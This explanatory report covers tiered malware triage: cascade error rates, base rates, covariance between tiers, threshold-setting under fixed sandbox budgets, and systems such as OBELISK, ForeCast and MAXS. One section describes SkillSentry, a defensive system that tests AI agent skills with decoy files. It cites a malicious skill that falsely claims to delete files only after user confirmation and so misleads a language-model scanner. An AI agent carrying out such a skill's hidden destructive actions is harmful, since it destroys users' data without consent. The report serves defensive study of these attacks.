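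The test was probably easier than real use. All the benign programs came from one Windows 10 installation, and a single malware family, Heodo, made up over 40% of the dataset. The experiments tested the emulator's classifications, which are only one part of the proposed design. How many sandbox runs the design would save depends on how many samples the emulator can classify with confidence.

### Using static findings to plan the run

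In the designs described so far, the first tier decides whether to run a sample, but it can also help decide how to run it. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, built a system that reads an agent skill for suspicious passages and then creates the conditions in which each one would take effect.

A language model first works out what the skill needs to do its advertised job. For each passage that seems to go beyond that, it writes a test plan with a possible trigger, the expected action and the evidence that would confirm it. A separate review discards plans that the skill's contents do not support.

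For each remaining plan, SkillSentry prepares two simulated environments. One contains only what the task requires. The other also contains a decoy, such as a fake password file, that might trigger the suspected behaviour. An agent performs the same task twice in each environment, once with the skill and once without it. Comparing the four runs separates the skill's effects from what the agent would have done anyway. SkillSentry classifies the skill as unsafe only if a harmful action was completed, was caused by the skill and was unnecessary for the skill's advertised job.

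One skill in the tests, oura-briefing, contained the claim that it deleted temporary files only after the user confirmed. A scanner that used a language model to read the skill treated this claim as true. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without confirming anything. The files disappeared only when the skill was enabled. Chen and colleagues' static scanner missed this kind of destructive but ordinary-looking command in all 11 cases.

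Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with several static scanners, including Skill Vetter, a set of instructions for a language model to review a skill. On the SkillTrustBench benchmark, SkillSentry caught 96.1% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4.2% of benign ones. The version of Skill Vetter with the highest recall caught 97.5% but wrongly flagged 49.5%. On MalSkillBench, SkillSentry caught 94.7% with 2.3% false positives, while the same version of Skill Vetter caught 98.7% with 3.9%. Running the skills did not increase recall on either benchmark. Its main benefit was fewer false alarms, and that benefit was much larger on SkillTrustBench.

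Dynamic analysis depended on the static findings. When Li and colleagues removed those findings and ran skills on unguided tasks, recall fell to 8% on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench, compared with 80% and 84% for static analysis alone. These percentages are consistent with only about 25 harmful skills per benchmark, whereas the full system's results appear to come from the complete benchmarks, so the exact differences are uncertain. But the small sample can't explain a drop from around 20 detections to one or two.

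SkillSentry took an average of 119 seconds per skill on SkillTrustBench, while the other scanners took 2 to 51 seconds. Its language model processed almost 190,000 input tokens (pieces of text) per skill. Testing the 138,133 public skills from the previous section one at a time would take about 190 days. SkillSentry is therefore better suited to the second tier than the first.

If SkillSentry cannot reach the behaviour it is testing for, it marks the skill as unresolved instead of safe. This avoids treating a run where nothing harmful happens as evidence of good behaviour. But it only works for behaviour flagged in the initial reading. If that reading misses a harmful passage, SkillSentry won't deliberately create the conditions that would trigger the harmful behaviour.

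## How do the errors of two tiers combine when real threats are rare?

Like SkillSentry, ordinary triage can't catch malicious files that its first tier misses, because the sandbox never runs files that tier has cleared. But the first tier also removes most of the benign samples that the sandbox might have flagged by mistake. Whether fewer false alarms justify the missed threats depends mostly on how rare malicious samples are and whether the two tiers tend to be wrong about the same samples.

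### Multiplying the rates

Consider a pipeline in which the first tier can only clear a sample or escalate it, and the second tier makes the final decision on everything it receives. This pipeline catches a malicious sample only if the first tier escalates it and the second tier then flags it. The probability of both events is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first:

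overall recall = first-tier recall × conditional recall

If the first tier escalates 95% of malicious samples and the second catches 90% of those, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Overall recall can't exceed first-tier recall, here 95%, however good the second tier is, because the malicious samples that the first tier misses never reach the sandbox.

A false alarm also needs two events, since both tiers have to be wrong about the same benign sample:

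overall false-positive rate = first-tier false-positive rate × second-tier false-positive rate on escalated samples

If the two tiers have false-positive rates of 2% and 1%, the product is 0.02%, or one benign sample in 5,000. Detection rates also multiply, but because they are close to one, their product stays fairly close to one. A second check can therefore remove nearly all the false alarms while losing only a modest share of the real detections.

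Neither rule assumes that the tiers make independent errors. People introduce that assumption when they measure a sandbox's recall on a general collection of malware and use it in place of conditional recall.

Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, used both products to design a fast face detector. The detector examines millions of small windows at different positions and scales in a set of photographs, and almost none contain a face. It uses a series of classifiers, which they called a cascade. Each classifier either rejects a window or passes it to the next, and the detector reports a face only if a window passes them all. The products are exact because Viola and Jones defined each classifier's rates on the examples that reach it.

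In their illustration, ten classifiers each pass 99% of the faces and 30% of the other windows that reach them. The cascade then finds 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the faces, and wrongly accepts 0.30¹⁰, or about six in a million, of the other windows. Each classifier needs very high recall but doesn't have to be precise. If each passed only 95% of the faces, the cascade would find about 60% of them.

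The detector had 38 stages and used 6,060 features, mostly simple comparisons of brightness between parts of a window. The first stage used two features and took about 60 processor instructions, but rejected about half of the non-faces and kept nearly all the faces. Because most windows failed early, the detector computed an average of eight features per window. It examined at least 18.9 million windows in 130 photographs containing 507 faces, and found 91.4% of the faces with 50 false detections.

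Viola and Jones also compared a single classifier that used 200 features with a cascade of ten classifiers that used 20 each. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was almost ten times faster. They describe an earlier, simple form of two-tier triage, a face detector from 1998 in which a fast neural network selected regions for a slower, more accurate one.

### A million samples

Suppose a malware triage system receives 1,000,000 samples, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious and 999,000 are benign. The first tier has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, so it escalates 950 malicious samples and 19,980 benign ones. The sandbox then runs all 20,930 and flags 90% of the malicious samples and 1% of the benign ones. This gives 855 detections and about 200 false alarms, for a precision of 81%.

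The pipeline misses 145 malicious samples. The first tier clears 50 of them, and the sandbox clears the other 95. A perfect sandbox would catch only those 95, because the samples cleared by the first tier never reach it.

With the same error rates but no first tier, the sandbox would catch 900 malicious samples, 45 more than the two tiers together. But it would also flag 9,990 benign samples, so precision would be 8%, and it would need 1,000,000 runs, almost 48 times as many as with both tiers. Analysts in Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues' study needed two and a quarter minutes per file for a cursory look. At that rate, checking every flagged sample would take about 408 hours, compared with 40 hours for the two-tier pipeline.

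The sandbox is equally accurate in both cases, but it receives a different mix of samples. The full stream has 999 benign samples for every malicious one. The first tier passes 95% of malicious samples and 2% of benign ones to the sandbox, which divides that ratio by 47.5, to 21 to one. The sandbox then flags 90% of the malicious samples it receives and 1% of the benign ones, which divides the ratio by 90, to 0.23 false alarms per detection.

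If malicious samples are ten times rarer, most of these numbers barely change. The table shows both pipelines at both base rates.

| Pipeline | Base rate | Sandbox runs | Malicious samples caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tiers | 0.1% | 20,930 | 855 | 200 | 81% |
| Sandbox alone | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Both tiers | 0.01% | 20,093 | 86 | 200 | 30% |
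| Sandbox alone | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

When the number of malicious samples falls by 90%, the two-tier system needs only 4% fewer dynamic analysis runs. Recall stays at 85.5% and false alarms stay at about 200, but precision drops from 81% to 30% because there are far fewer real detections.

This makes published results easy to misread. Ponte and colleagues report that one configuration of OBELISK caught about 96% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. Nearly half of the files in their test set were malicious, so its precision, the share of flagged files that are malware, would be about 99%. At the same two rates, precision would be about 9% in a stream with 0.1% malware. Recall and false-positive rates can carry over from a test to real use if the samples are similar, but precision can't unless the base rate is also the same.

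### Axelsson's argument

The best-known statement of this problem in computer security is about intrusion detection, the monitoring of a computer system for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical example. A test gives the correct result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the sick. People who overlook how rare the disease is tend to guess a much higher figure, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

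Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a few dozen workstations and servers. It writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. He used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that an alarm indicates a real intrusion, which is the detector's precision:

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

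Here *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. A detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one benign record in 100,000 has a precision of about 66%. If its recall drops to 70%, precision falls only to 58%. If instead the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do.

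The argument depends on how people respond to false alarms. Axelsson thought that a security officer would soon ignore a detector whose alarms were usually false, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. He relied on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which seemed to indicate that most would lose faith in a device even before half of its alarms were false. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support his view.

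He also compared his requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close to meeting it. He had assumed the base rate for an imaginary site, and he called for measurements to replace it. But the formula holds for any base rate, so a defender with a better estimate can use that instead.

The two tiers in the worked example would not meet Axelsson's standard either. Their combined false-positive rate is one in 5,000, 20 times what the standard allows. With his log records grouped into 100,000 daily events of ten records each, the two tiers would raise about 20 false alarms a day and catch an average of 1.7 intrusions. By comparison, the second tier alone would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day.

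When the second tier is automatic, a sandbox handles the first tier's false alarms instead of a person. In the worked example, only 4.5% of the samples that the first tier escalates are malicious. A person who received them might well stop paying attention, but a sandbox analyzes every sample the same way, so the first tier's low precision only increases the amount of computing needed.

### Benign samples determine the cost

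The escalation rate has two parts, one for malicious samples and one for benign ones:

escalation rate = *b* × first-tier recall + (1 − *b*) × first-tier false-positive rate

At a base rate of 0.1%, malicious samples sent to the sandbox make up 0.095% of the stream, and benign ones make up 1.998%. More than 95% of sandbox runs are therefore on benign samples, and at a base rate of 0.01%, more than 99% are. Viola and Jones used the same fact to estimate the speed of their face detector. Because faces are so rare, the share of windows that each stage passes on nearly equals its false-positive rate.

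Improving the first tier's recall therefore adds very few second-tier runs, as long as the false-positive rate stays the same. Raising recall from 95% to 99% would add 40 runs and catch 36 more malicious samples. Reducing the false-positive rate from 2% to 1% would save 9,990 runs, nearly half of the total. In practice, lowering the threshold to gain recall also escalates more benign samples, so improving one rate without worsening the other takes a better classifier.

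In the standard version of OBELISK, the first tier clears only files on an allowlist. Its static model flags files it considers malicious and sends the rest to the emulator. Most benign programs therefore go through every step, and the average file takes at least four seconds, about ten times as long as in most of the versions whose static model can also clear files. Only about half the files in the test set were benign. In a stream where 99.9% are benign and few are on the allowlist, the average would approach 8.4 seconds, the full time for feature extraction and emulation.

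### When the first tier can also flag

Many first tiers, including the usual OBELISK design with an uncertainty band, can also flag a sample without sending it to the second tier. The pipeline then has two ways to catch a malicious sample:

overall recall = share flagged at once + share escalated × conditional recall

The false-positive rate follows the same formula, using the shares of benign samples instead of malicious ones. The ceiling on detection does not change, because the second tier never receives the malicious samples that the first one clears.

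Suppose the first tier now flags 600 of the 1,000 malicious samples immediately, escalates 350 and still clears 50. It also flags 100 benign samples immediately and escalates the remaining 19,880. The sandbox now needs 20,230 runs, only 3% fewer, because malicious samples were a small part of its work. False alarms rise from 200 to about 299, because the sandbox would have cleared about 99 of the 100 benign samples that the first tier flagged.

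Whether recall improves depends on which malicious samples the sandbox misses. If its misses are spread evenly, it catches 315 of the 350 it receives, and the pipeline catches 915 in total. The 60 extra detections are samples that the first tier flagged but the sandbox would have cleared. However, the 600 samples that the first tier flags at once are the obvious cases, and the sandbox might have caught all of them anyway. Its 95 misses would then all be among the other 350, so it would catch 255 of those and the pipeline would catch 855, the same as before.

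In that second case, conditional recall falls from 90% to 73% because the same sandbox receives harder samples. Viola and Jones noticed the same effect in their cascade, where later classifiers received only the windows that earlier ones had wrongly accepted, and had higher false-positive rates at the same recall. A vendor's recall figure for all malware can therefore be much too high for a sandbox that receives only the uncertain cases.

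### When both tiers are wrong about the same samples

The worked example uses the same sandbox error rates for escalated samples as for the whole stream. This is correct if the sandbox's errors are unrelated to the first tier's. But a malware author who encrypts a program to hide it from scanners may also have it check for signs of a sandbox, which makes it hard for both tiers to analyze.

Say that 100 of the 1,000 malicious samples are hard for both tiers to detect. The first tier escalates 50 of them and all 900 ordinary ones, so its recall is still 95%. If the sandbox ran on all 1,000 samples, it would catch 50 hard ones and 850 ordinary ones, so its recall is still 90%. Together the two tiers catch 850 ordinary samples and 25 hard ones, or 875 in total.

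That is 20 more than with independent errors, because the two tiers' misses overlap more. In both cases the first tier misses 50 malicious samples and the sandbox would miss 100 if it ran everything, so the more these two groups overlap, the fewer samples the pipeline misses in total. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, a study of combined medical tests, gives the general rule that when two tests agree more often than chance would predict, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative. Here the sandbox catches 92% of the malicious samples that the first tier escalates, but would catch only 50% of those the first tier clears.

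The pipeline catches only one in four of the hard samples, which is not visible in its overall recall of 87.5%. If hard samples became half of all malware, for example because attackers learned which techniques worked, overall recall would fall to about 60%.

The overlap also hurts a pipeline whose first tier can flag samples but never clear them, because the sandbox has to catch what the first tier misses. If the errors were independent, 5 of the 1,000 malicious samples would get past both tiers, compared with 25 in the example with 100 hard samples.

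Both tiers can also wrongly flag the same benign samples, and this matters more when threats are rare. For example, a legitimate tool for testing a network's defences contains suspicious code and behaves suspiciously. If the sandbox flags 1% of all benign samples but 10% of those that the first tier escalates, the pipeline produces 1,998 false alarms instead of 200. Even with 875 detections, precision falls to 30%, about as low as when malicious samples were ten times rarer.

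Researchers who evaluate medical tests express the overlap as a covariance, which measures how much more often two tests are wrong together than they would be by chance. The formula in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, translates to:

overall false-positive rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂ + covariance

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the tiers' false-positive rates on all benign samples. In the example, their product contributes 0.02% and the covariance adds 0.18%, for a total of 0.2%. The covariance has an upper limit, because two tests can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses this limit in simulations and sets the covariance to half of it to represent moderate dependence. The table follows the same convention for both malicious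 and benign samples in the worked example.

| Overlap between the tiers' errors | Malicious samples caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent errors) | 855 | 200 | 81% |
| Half the maximum | 878 | 5,095 | 15% |
| Maximum | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

The last row, at maximum overlap, matches the result of running every sample in the sandbox because the first tier escalates every sample that the sandbox would flag, rightly or wrongly. The first tier still saves 98% of the runs, but it adds no evidence of its own. The 81% precision in the worked example therefore depends on the first tier providing evidence that the sandbox doesn't. The middle row shows how quickly that benefit can shrink, though its overlap of half the maximum is a conventional choice, not one measured from real malware detectors.

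Running a doubtful sample a second time may not help. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeating a weak test can eventually settle whether someone has a rare disease, but only if the repetitions make independent errors. A program that detects a sandbox on the first run will probably detect it on the second, so a second run in a different kind of environment would provide better evidence.

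### How much do real errors overlap?

The best way to learn how the two tiers' errors combine would be to run the same samples through both and count how many both get wrong. Published comparisons often give only each method's average, but some contain indirect evidence.

The comparison of static and dynamic classifiers that Vitale describes first appeared in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023), which he co-authored. The paper lists the ten malware families on which each classifier did worst. The static classifier caught between 40% and 62% of the samples in each of its ten families, while the dynamic classifier caught none in its ten. Viruses and grayware, which is unwanted software that isn't clearly malicious, are prominent in both lists. This suggests that some types of program are hard for both methods, and grayware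 may be hard partly because it's unclear what should count as malicious. But no family appears in both lists, so the two methods mostly failed on different malware, at least among the most difficult families.

The study also tested whether packing explains the static classifier's errors. It found practically no correlation (0.015) between the share of a family's samples that were packed and the share the classifier caught. So a static classifier won't necessarily miss a packed file, and packing alone may cause less overlap than the example with 100 hard samples implies. However, the team identified only known packers, which covered 22% of the samples. They may have missed custom packers, which are more likely to come from an author who also tries to evade sandboxes.

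Tools that work in similar ways probably share more errors. Raff and Nicholas describe research on VirusTotal which found that many antivirus engines' verdicts are correlated, and that some engines seem to change their verdicts in response to others'. The same research found that false-positive rates can be much higher on packed benign files. A second engine of the same type might therefore repeat many of the first one's false alarms. Viola and Jones trained three versions of their face detector and required two of them to agree. At 50 false detections, recall rose only from 91.4% to 92.1%, and they attributed the small gain to correlated errors.

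The problem is likely to be serious when both tiers are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on several datasets and found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong. The agreement was stronger between models that shared characteristics and, more surprisingly, between more accurate models. Using better models in both tiers could therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more similar.

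In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

These figures do not translate directly into a covariance for malware screening. A clear-or-flag decision has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong about a sample always agree. The covariance depends on how often they are wrong about the same sample, and the failed vote is better evidence of that than the 87% is. It suggests that a second language model adds less than its own accuracy would imply. Chen and colleagues' static scanner was better at detecting steganography, while the language model they tested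 was better at detecting attacks that execute a binary file. The errors of such a pair should overlap less than those of two language models.

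## How should thresholds be set when the budget is fixed?

The worked example assumed that the first tier had 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. In practice, designers set these rates by choosing the scores at which the first tier clears, flags or escalates a sample.

### Two thresholds or one?

In OBELISK, Ponte and colleagues set both thresholds of the uncertainty band with a single number, δ. The static model clears a file if its estimated probability of malware is at most δ, and flags it if the probability is at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1, the emulator receives the files with probabilities between 10% and 90%. The team also trained the emulator's classifier only on files in this band, so it learned from the kind of file it would have to classify. A designer who moves the thresholds in such a system should therefore retrain the second-tier classifier too.

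The band of cases treated as uncertain can be narrow. *Don't Trust Us* (Massidda, Soi and Giacinto, 2026) describes a detector for Android apps that sends uncertain cases to a sandbox containing no real user data. The static stage had an F1 of 0.87 and escalated only 6.7% of the test apps. A wider band would send more of the static model's mistakes to the sandbox for correction, but it would also require more runs.

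A first tier with only the upper threshold can flag samples but not clear them, so it saves few sandbox runs when malware is rare. If the first tier in the worked example flagged 600 malicious and 100 benign samples but cleared none, the sandbox would still have to run the other 999,300, a saving of less than 0.1%.

Nearly all the savings in dynamic analysis come from the lower threshold, because it removes benign samples from the queue. The upper threshold mainly lets the defender block an obvious threat without waiting for a run to finish.

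### What is a run worth?

A defender can choose the lower threshold by comparing the price of a run, *c*, with the loss the run is expected to prevent, *prL*, where *p* is the probability that a sample is malicious, *r* is the conditional recall and *L* is the loss from a missed malicious sample.

If the defender clears the sample, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If the defender escalates it, the run costs *c*, and the loss still occurs when the sample is malicious and the sandbox misses it. The expected cost is then *c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. Escalating is better when this is the smaller amount, which simplifies to:

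*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose a miss costs as much as 1,000 runs and conditional recall is 90%. The cut-off is then 1 / (0.9 × 1,000), or about 0.11%. If a file has a 0.5% chance of being malicious, running it averts a loss worth 4.5 runs on average, so the run is worthwhile. At a 0.05% chance, the averted loss averages only 0.45 runs, so the defender should clear the file without running it.

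At the cut-off, 899 of every 900 files are benign. Running them in the sandbox is still worthwhile if the estimate of *L* is right, though a defender who saw only the results might think the runs were wasted. That estimate is usually the weakest part of the calculation. A missed file might mean reinstalling one laptop or losing a hospital's records, and if the loss were equivalent to 10,000 runs instead of 1,000, the cut-off would be ten times lower.

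The formula also leaves out the sandbox's false alarms. Suppose each one costs as much as 100 runs, and the sandbox flags 1% of the benign files it receives. Escalating a benign file then costs as much as two runs on average, instead of one, so the cut-off doubles to about 0.22%.

The same costs determine the upper threshold. Flagging a file immediately risks a false alarm, while escalating it uses a sandbox run and risks the sandbox clearing malware. With these numbers, immediate flagging is better when the probability of malware is above about 49%. If the sandbox caught 99% of the malware among such suspicious files instead of 90%, the threshold would rise to about 90%, because escalation would miss less malware.

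OBELISK's thresholds are symmetric, unlike either of these pairs. A symmetric band makes sense if a miss and a false alarm are about equally harmful, but a defender who fears misses more should set both thresholds lower.

### When there are not enough runs

The cost rule assumes that the defender can do every run that is worthwhile. With a fixed number of machines, the defender has to rank the files by how much loss a run would prevent, then run them in that order until the budget runs out.

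The table divides the 1,000,000 files into five groups by their probability of being malicious. The numbers are invented, but they add up to the same 1,000 malicious files as before. The loss is again 1,000 runs per miss and conditional recall is 90%, but this example leaves out losses from false alarms.

| Probability of malware | Files | Malicious files | Loss averted per run, in runs | Runs with a budget of 10,000 |
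|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 90 | 2,000 |
| 2% | 8,000 | 160 | 18 | 7,000 |
| 0.5% | 20,000 | 100 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 0.004% | 969,000 | 40 | 0.04 | 0 |

With no limit on runs, the defender would run the 31,000 files in the top four groups and catch 864 malicious ones. With 10,000 runs, the defender catches 756. Cutting the runs by about two thirds reduces detections by only an eighth because the defender skips the least suspicious files.

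The shadow price is the value of one more run. Here it is 18, because an extra run would go to one of the 1,000 leftover files that each have a 2% chance of being malicious. The defender should be willing to rent extra capacity at up to 18 times the normal price. After 1,000 more runs, the shadow price drops to 4.5. After another 20,000, it drops to 0.04, and more capacity is no longer worth renting. The defender should then leave spare machines idle except for random checks that make the first tier harder to exploit.

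The shadow price replaces the ordinary price in the cost rule. Dividing 18 by 900 gives a threshold of 2%, compared with 0.11% when runs were unlimited. On a day with fewer suspicious files, the shadow price and the threshold would both be lower. A fixed threshold will exceed the budget on busy days and leave useful runs unused on quiet ones.

If every miss does the same harm, the defender can spend a fixed budget well without knowing how much harm that is, because the amount does not affect the order of the files. The amount matters only for deciding whether the budget is the right size. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a related method for classifiers that can decline to decide. The designer sets two limits on how often the classifier may decline, instead of estimating the harm from errors.

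### The statistics behind the rule

Ranking files by suspicion follows from a theorem about hypothesis tests, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. In triage, a test can err by escalating a benign file or by clearing a malicious one. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved which test makes the fewest errors of one kind for a given rate of the other. That test escalates every file whose likelihood ratio exceeds a constant set by the permitted false-positive rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often malicious files have the observed features than benign files do. Any other test with the same false-positive rate has to swap some files with high ratios for files with lower ones, so it catches less malware. When malware is rare, almost all runs go to benign files, so a budget of runs is nearly the same thing as a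 limit on the false-positive rate. Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two errors to the investigator.

They also mentioned that an investigator may remain in doubt, but they did not assign a cost to that outcome. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) does so for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an item instead of classifying it. In his model, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, errors and rejections both have a cost, and the best system rejects an item when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the cost of rejecting it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version, in which an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*. The system clears items with a probability below *c*, flags those above 1 − *c* and rejects the rest, so a *c* of 0.2 gives a band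 from 20% to 80%. OBELISK's band has the same form, with δ in place of *c*. Chow's rule in this form treats both kinds of error as equally costly and ignores what happens after a rejection. If a run costs a thousandth as much as a miss, Chow's rule puts the lower threshold at 0.1%, while the cost rule puts it at 0.11% because the sandbox misses a tenth of the malware it receives.

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test for evidence that arrives one piece at a time. The tester sets a lower and an upper bound on the likelihood ratio, updates the ratio after each observation, and stops when it reaches either bound. Suppose a defender will accept flagging about 1% of benign files and clearing about 5% of malicious ones. The bounds are then roughly 0.05 and 95. If three independent clues are 5, 4 and 6 times as common in malware as in benign files, the ratio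 goes from 5 to 20 to 120, and the defender flags the file after the third. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average. It often needs at least 50% fewer than a test that fixes the number in advance, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test*. Tiered triage also has an uncertainty band between two bounds. But the theorem treats all observations as taking the same time, while an emulator run takes far longer than static feature extraction. It also assumes independent observations, and different tiers may misclassify the same files. The theorem therefore supports using a band but doesn't determine the best thresholds.

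### When does a score of 0.6 mean 60%?

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 2% of files with a score of 2% are malicious. The cost rule compares a probability with a price, so it needs calibrated scores, but many classifiers are trained on a mix of files that differs greatly from the real stream.

The example file from the first section had a static score of 0.6. Suppose the model was trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign files and is well calibrated for that mix. A score of 0.6 then means odds of 1.5 to 1 that the file is malicious. In a stream with 999 benign files for every malicious one, the odds fall to 1.5 to 999, a probability of about 0.15%. This is just above the cut-off of 0.11%, so the file is worth running. If malware were ten times rarer, the probability would be about 0.015%, and the defender should clear a file with the same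 score.

A defender who only needs to rank files from one model does not need calibrated scores, because making every score ten times too high does not change the order. Calibration matters when losses differ between files, or when one queue contains programs and agent skills scored by different models. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes using a separate threshold for each class, and reports that this gave better results on remote-sensing images.

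Calibration is hardest to check at the low probabilities where the cut-off usually lies. If 10,000 files each have a true 0.11% chance of being malicious, a defender would expect about 11 malicious files, but chance alone could easily produce 7 or 15. The defender would also have to examine all 10,000 to find them.

A well-calibrated model does not stay calibrated, because the base rate changes, malware authors adopt new packers, and legitimate software changes. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) provides indirect evidence that static models are sensitive to such shifts. Models trained without ERMDS, a dataset with many obfuscated files, did substantially worse on it. Adding it to the training data made the models worse on another collection, SOREL-20M. The study measured detection, not calibration, but if a score separates malicious from benign files less well,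 it is unlikely to correspond to the same probability of malware as before.

Defenders can recalibrate with recent verdicts. But triage produces verdicts mainly for escalated files, so defenders learn little about whether the scores of cleared files are still right.

### Most malware, least harm or most information?

So far, we have assumed that every missed file does equal harm. In practice the harm varies, and the best order for the queue depends on what the defender wants from a run. The table compares three invented files, assuming 90% conditional recall for each. The last column counts the malware's control servers, through which its operators send it commands. A defender who learns a server's address can block it for everyone.

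| File | Probability of malware | Loss if missed, in runs | Expected detections per run | Expected loss averted, in runs | Expected new servers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible variant of an old worm | 40% | 200 | 0.36 | 72 | 0 |
| Possible variant of a botnet program | 20% | 1,000 | 0.18 | 180 | 0.18 |
| Unfamiliar program on a payroll server | 2% | 50,000 | 0.018 | 900 | 0.04 |

A defender who wants to catch the most malware runs the worm first and the payroll program last. One who wants to avert the most harm runs the payroll program first and the worm last, because a miss on the payroll server would do so much damage. One who wants to learn the most starts with the botnet program and leaves the worm until last, because analysts already know everything the worm does.

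Recall counts detections, so a pipeline tuned for high recall will tend to favour the worm. A company protecting its own computers has more reason to rank files by harm. An antivirus company may prefer to rank them by information, because blocking one newly discovered server can protect all its customers, including those who encounter files that the sandbox never runs. In principle, the company could express that benefit as loss averted and use a single ranking, but it would have to estimate how many infections each blocked server prevents.

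All three goals require ranking files by more than their probability of being malware. If the sandbox is unlikely to detect a file that is probably malicious, running that file may be less useful than running a less suspicious one. If run times differ, the defender should also divide the value of running each file by its run time.

### Choosing runs for what they reveal

ForeCast, an early system, ranked files by how much information it expected to get from running them. Neugschwandtner and colleagues assumed that all incoming files were malware, so they valued a run by what it would reveal. They used two measures, the number of new control servers and the number of files, settings, processes and services that a cleanup tool would have to deal with.

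ForeCast groups the malware it has already run according to how it behaved. For each new file, it collects information that is available without a run, such as antivirus labels, imported libraries and a hash of the file's structure. A classifier uses this information to estimate the probability that the file belongs to each group. Each group's score is the number of distinct useful findings from its members divided by the number of runs spent on them. ForeCast multiplies each probability by the group's score, adds the results and runs the files with the highest totals. It then updates the groups and scores, so files likely to belong to a group that stops producing anything new gradually move down the queue.

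The scores differed greatly between groups. In data from 2010, 29 samples of the spam program Cutwail revealed 26 potential control servers, while 16,370 samples of Allaple, the worm common in Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues' study, revealed none. Running more Allaple samples would therefore be almost useless, even though they are almost certainly malicious.

Malware operators change their servers more often than their code, so close variants can contact different servers. Earlier selection methods assumed that close variants would behave the same way and ran only one file from each set. In one group of 26 samples with only two distinct structural hashes, a defender who ran one sample per hash would have missed most of the 19 servers the group contacted.

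The researchers tested ForeCast by replaying two months of files that their sandbox had already run and simulating a sandbox limit of 15% of each day's files.

| Selection method | Potential control servers found | Share of all found in the full runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,645 | 17% |
| Spread across structural hashes | 2,504 | 26% |
| ForeCast | 3,857 | 40% |
| ForeCast with perfect predictions of behaviour | 5,271 | 55% |

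ForeCast found 134% more servers than random selection, even though its classifier's top choice among 1,303 groups was right only 68% of the time. Selection took 0.64 seconds per file, excluding the antivirus scans, compared with four minutes for a run. The count included some advertising servers unrelated to controlling malware. The test also did not use a stream of mostly benign files, so it does not measure how well such selection would find rare malware.

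### Stopping a run early

A defender can also analyse more samples on the same budget by shortening runs. Vadrevu and Perdisci (*MAXS*, 2016) developed a system that stops a run once it recognises the malware and predicts that running it longer would reveal nothing new.

MAXS groups earlier samples into families by the domain names they looked up. Each time a new sample looks up a name, MAXS calculates the probability that the sample belongs to each family, using a version of Wald's test that compares many hypotheses instead of two. Once a family is probable enough, MAXS checks how much its members' behaviour varies. The rest of the run is unlikely to reveal anything if they all look up the same names in the same order, but the run continues if each one looks up different names. In the main experiments, MAXS stopped a run when the estimated probability of an unseen name fell below 10%.

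Vadrevu and Perdisci tested MAXS on recorded runs from two working sandboxes, with time limits of four and six minutes. MAXS saved a median of 42.2% of the running time in one dataset and 45.5% in the other, while missing a median of 0.25% and 0.08% of the new domain names, respectively. They then added a static check that skipped the run if a file's structural features exactly matched those of a known family. With this check added, MAXS saved 51% of the time in the second dataset and missed 0.3% of the new names. Ten days after training its family profiles, MAXS still saved more than 38% of the time and missed less than 0.4% of the names.

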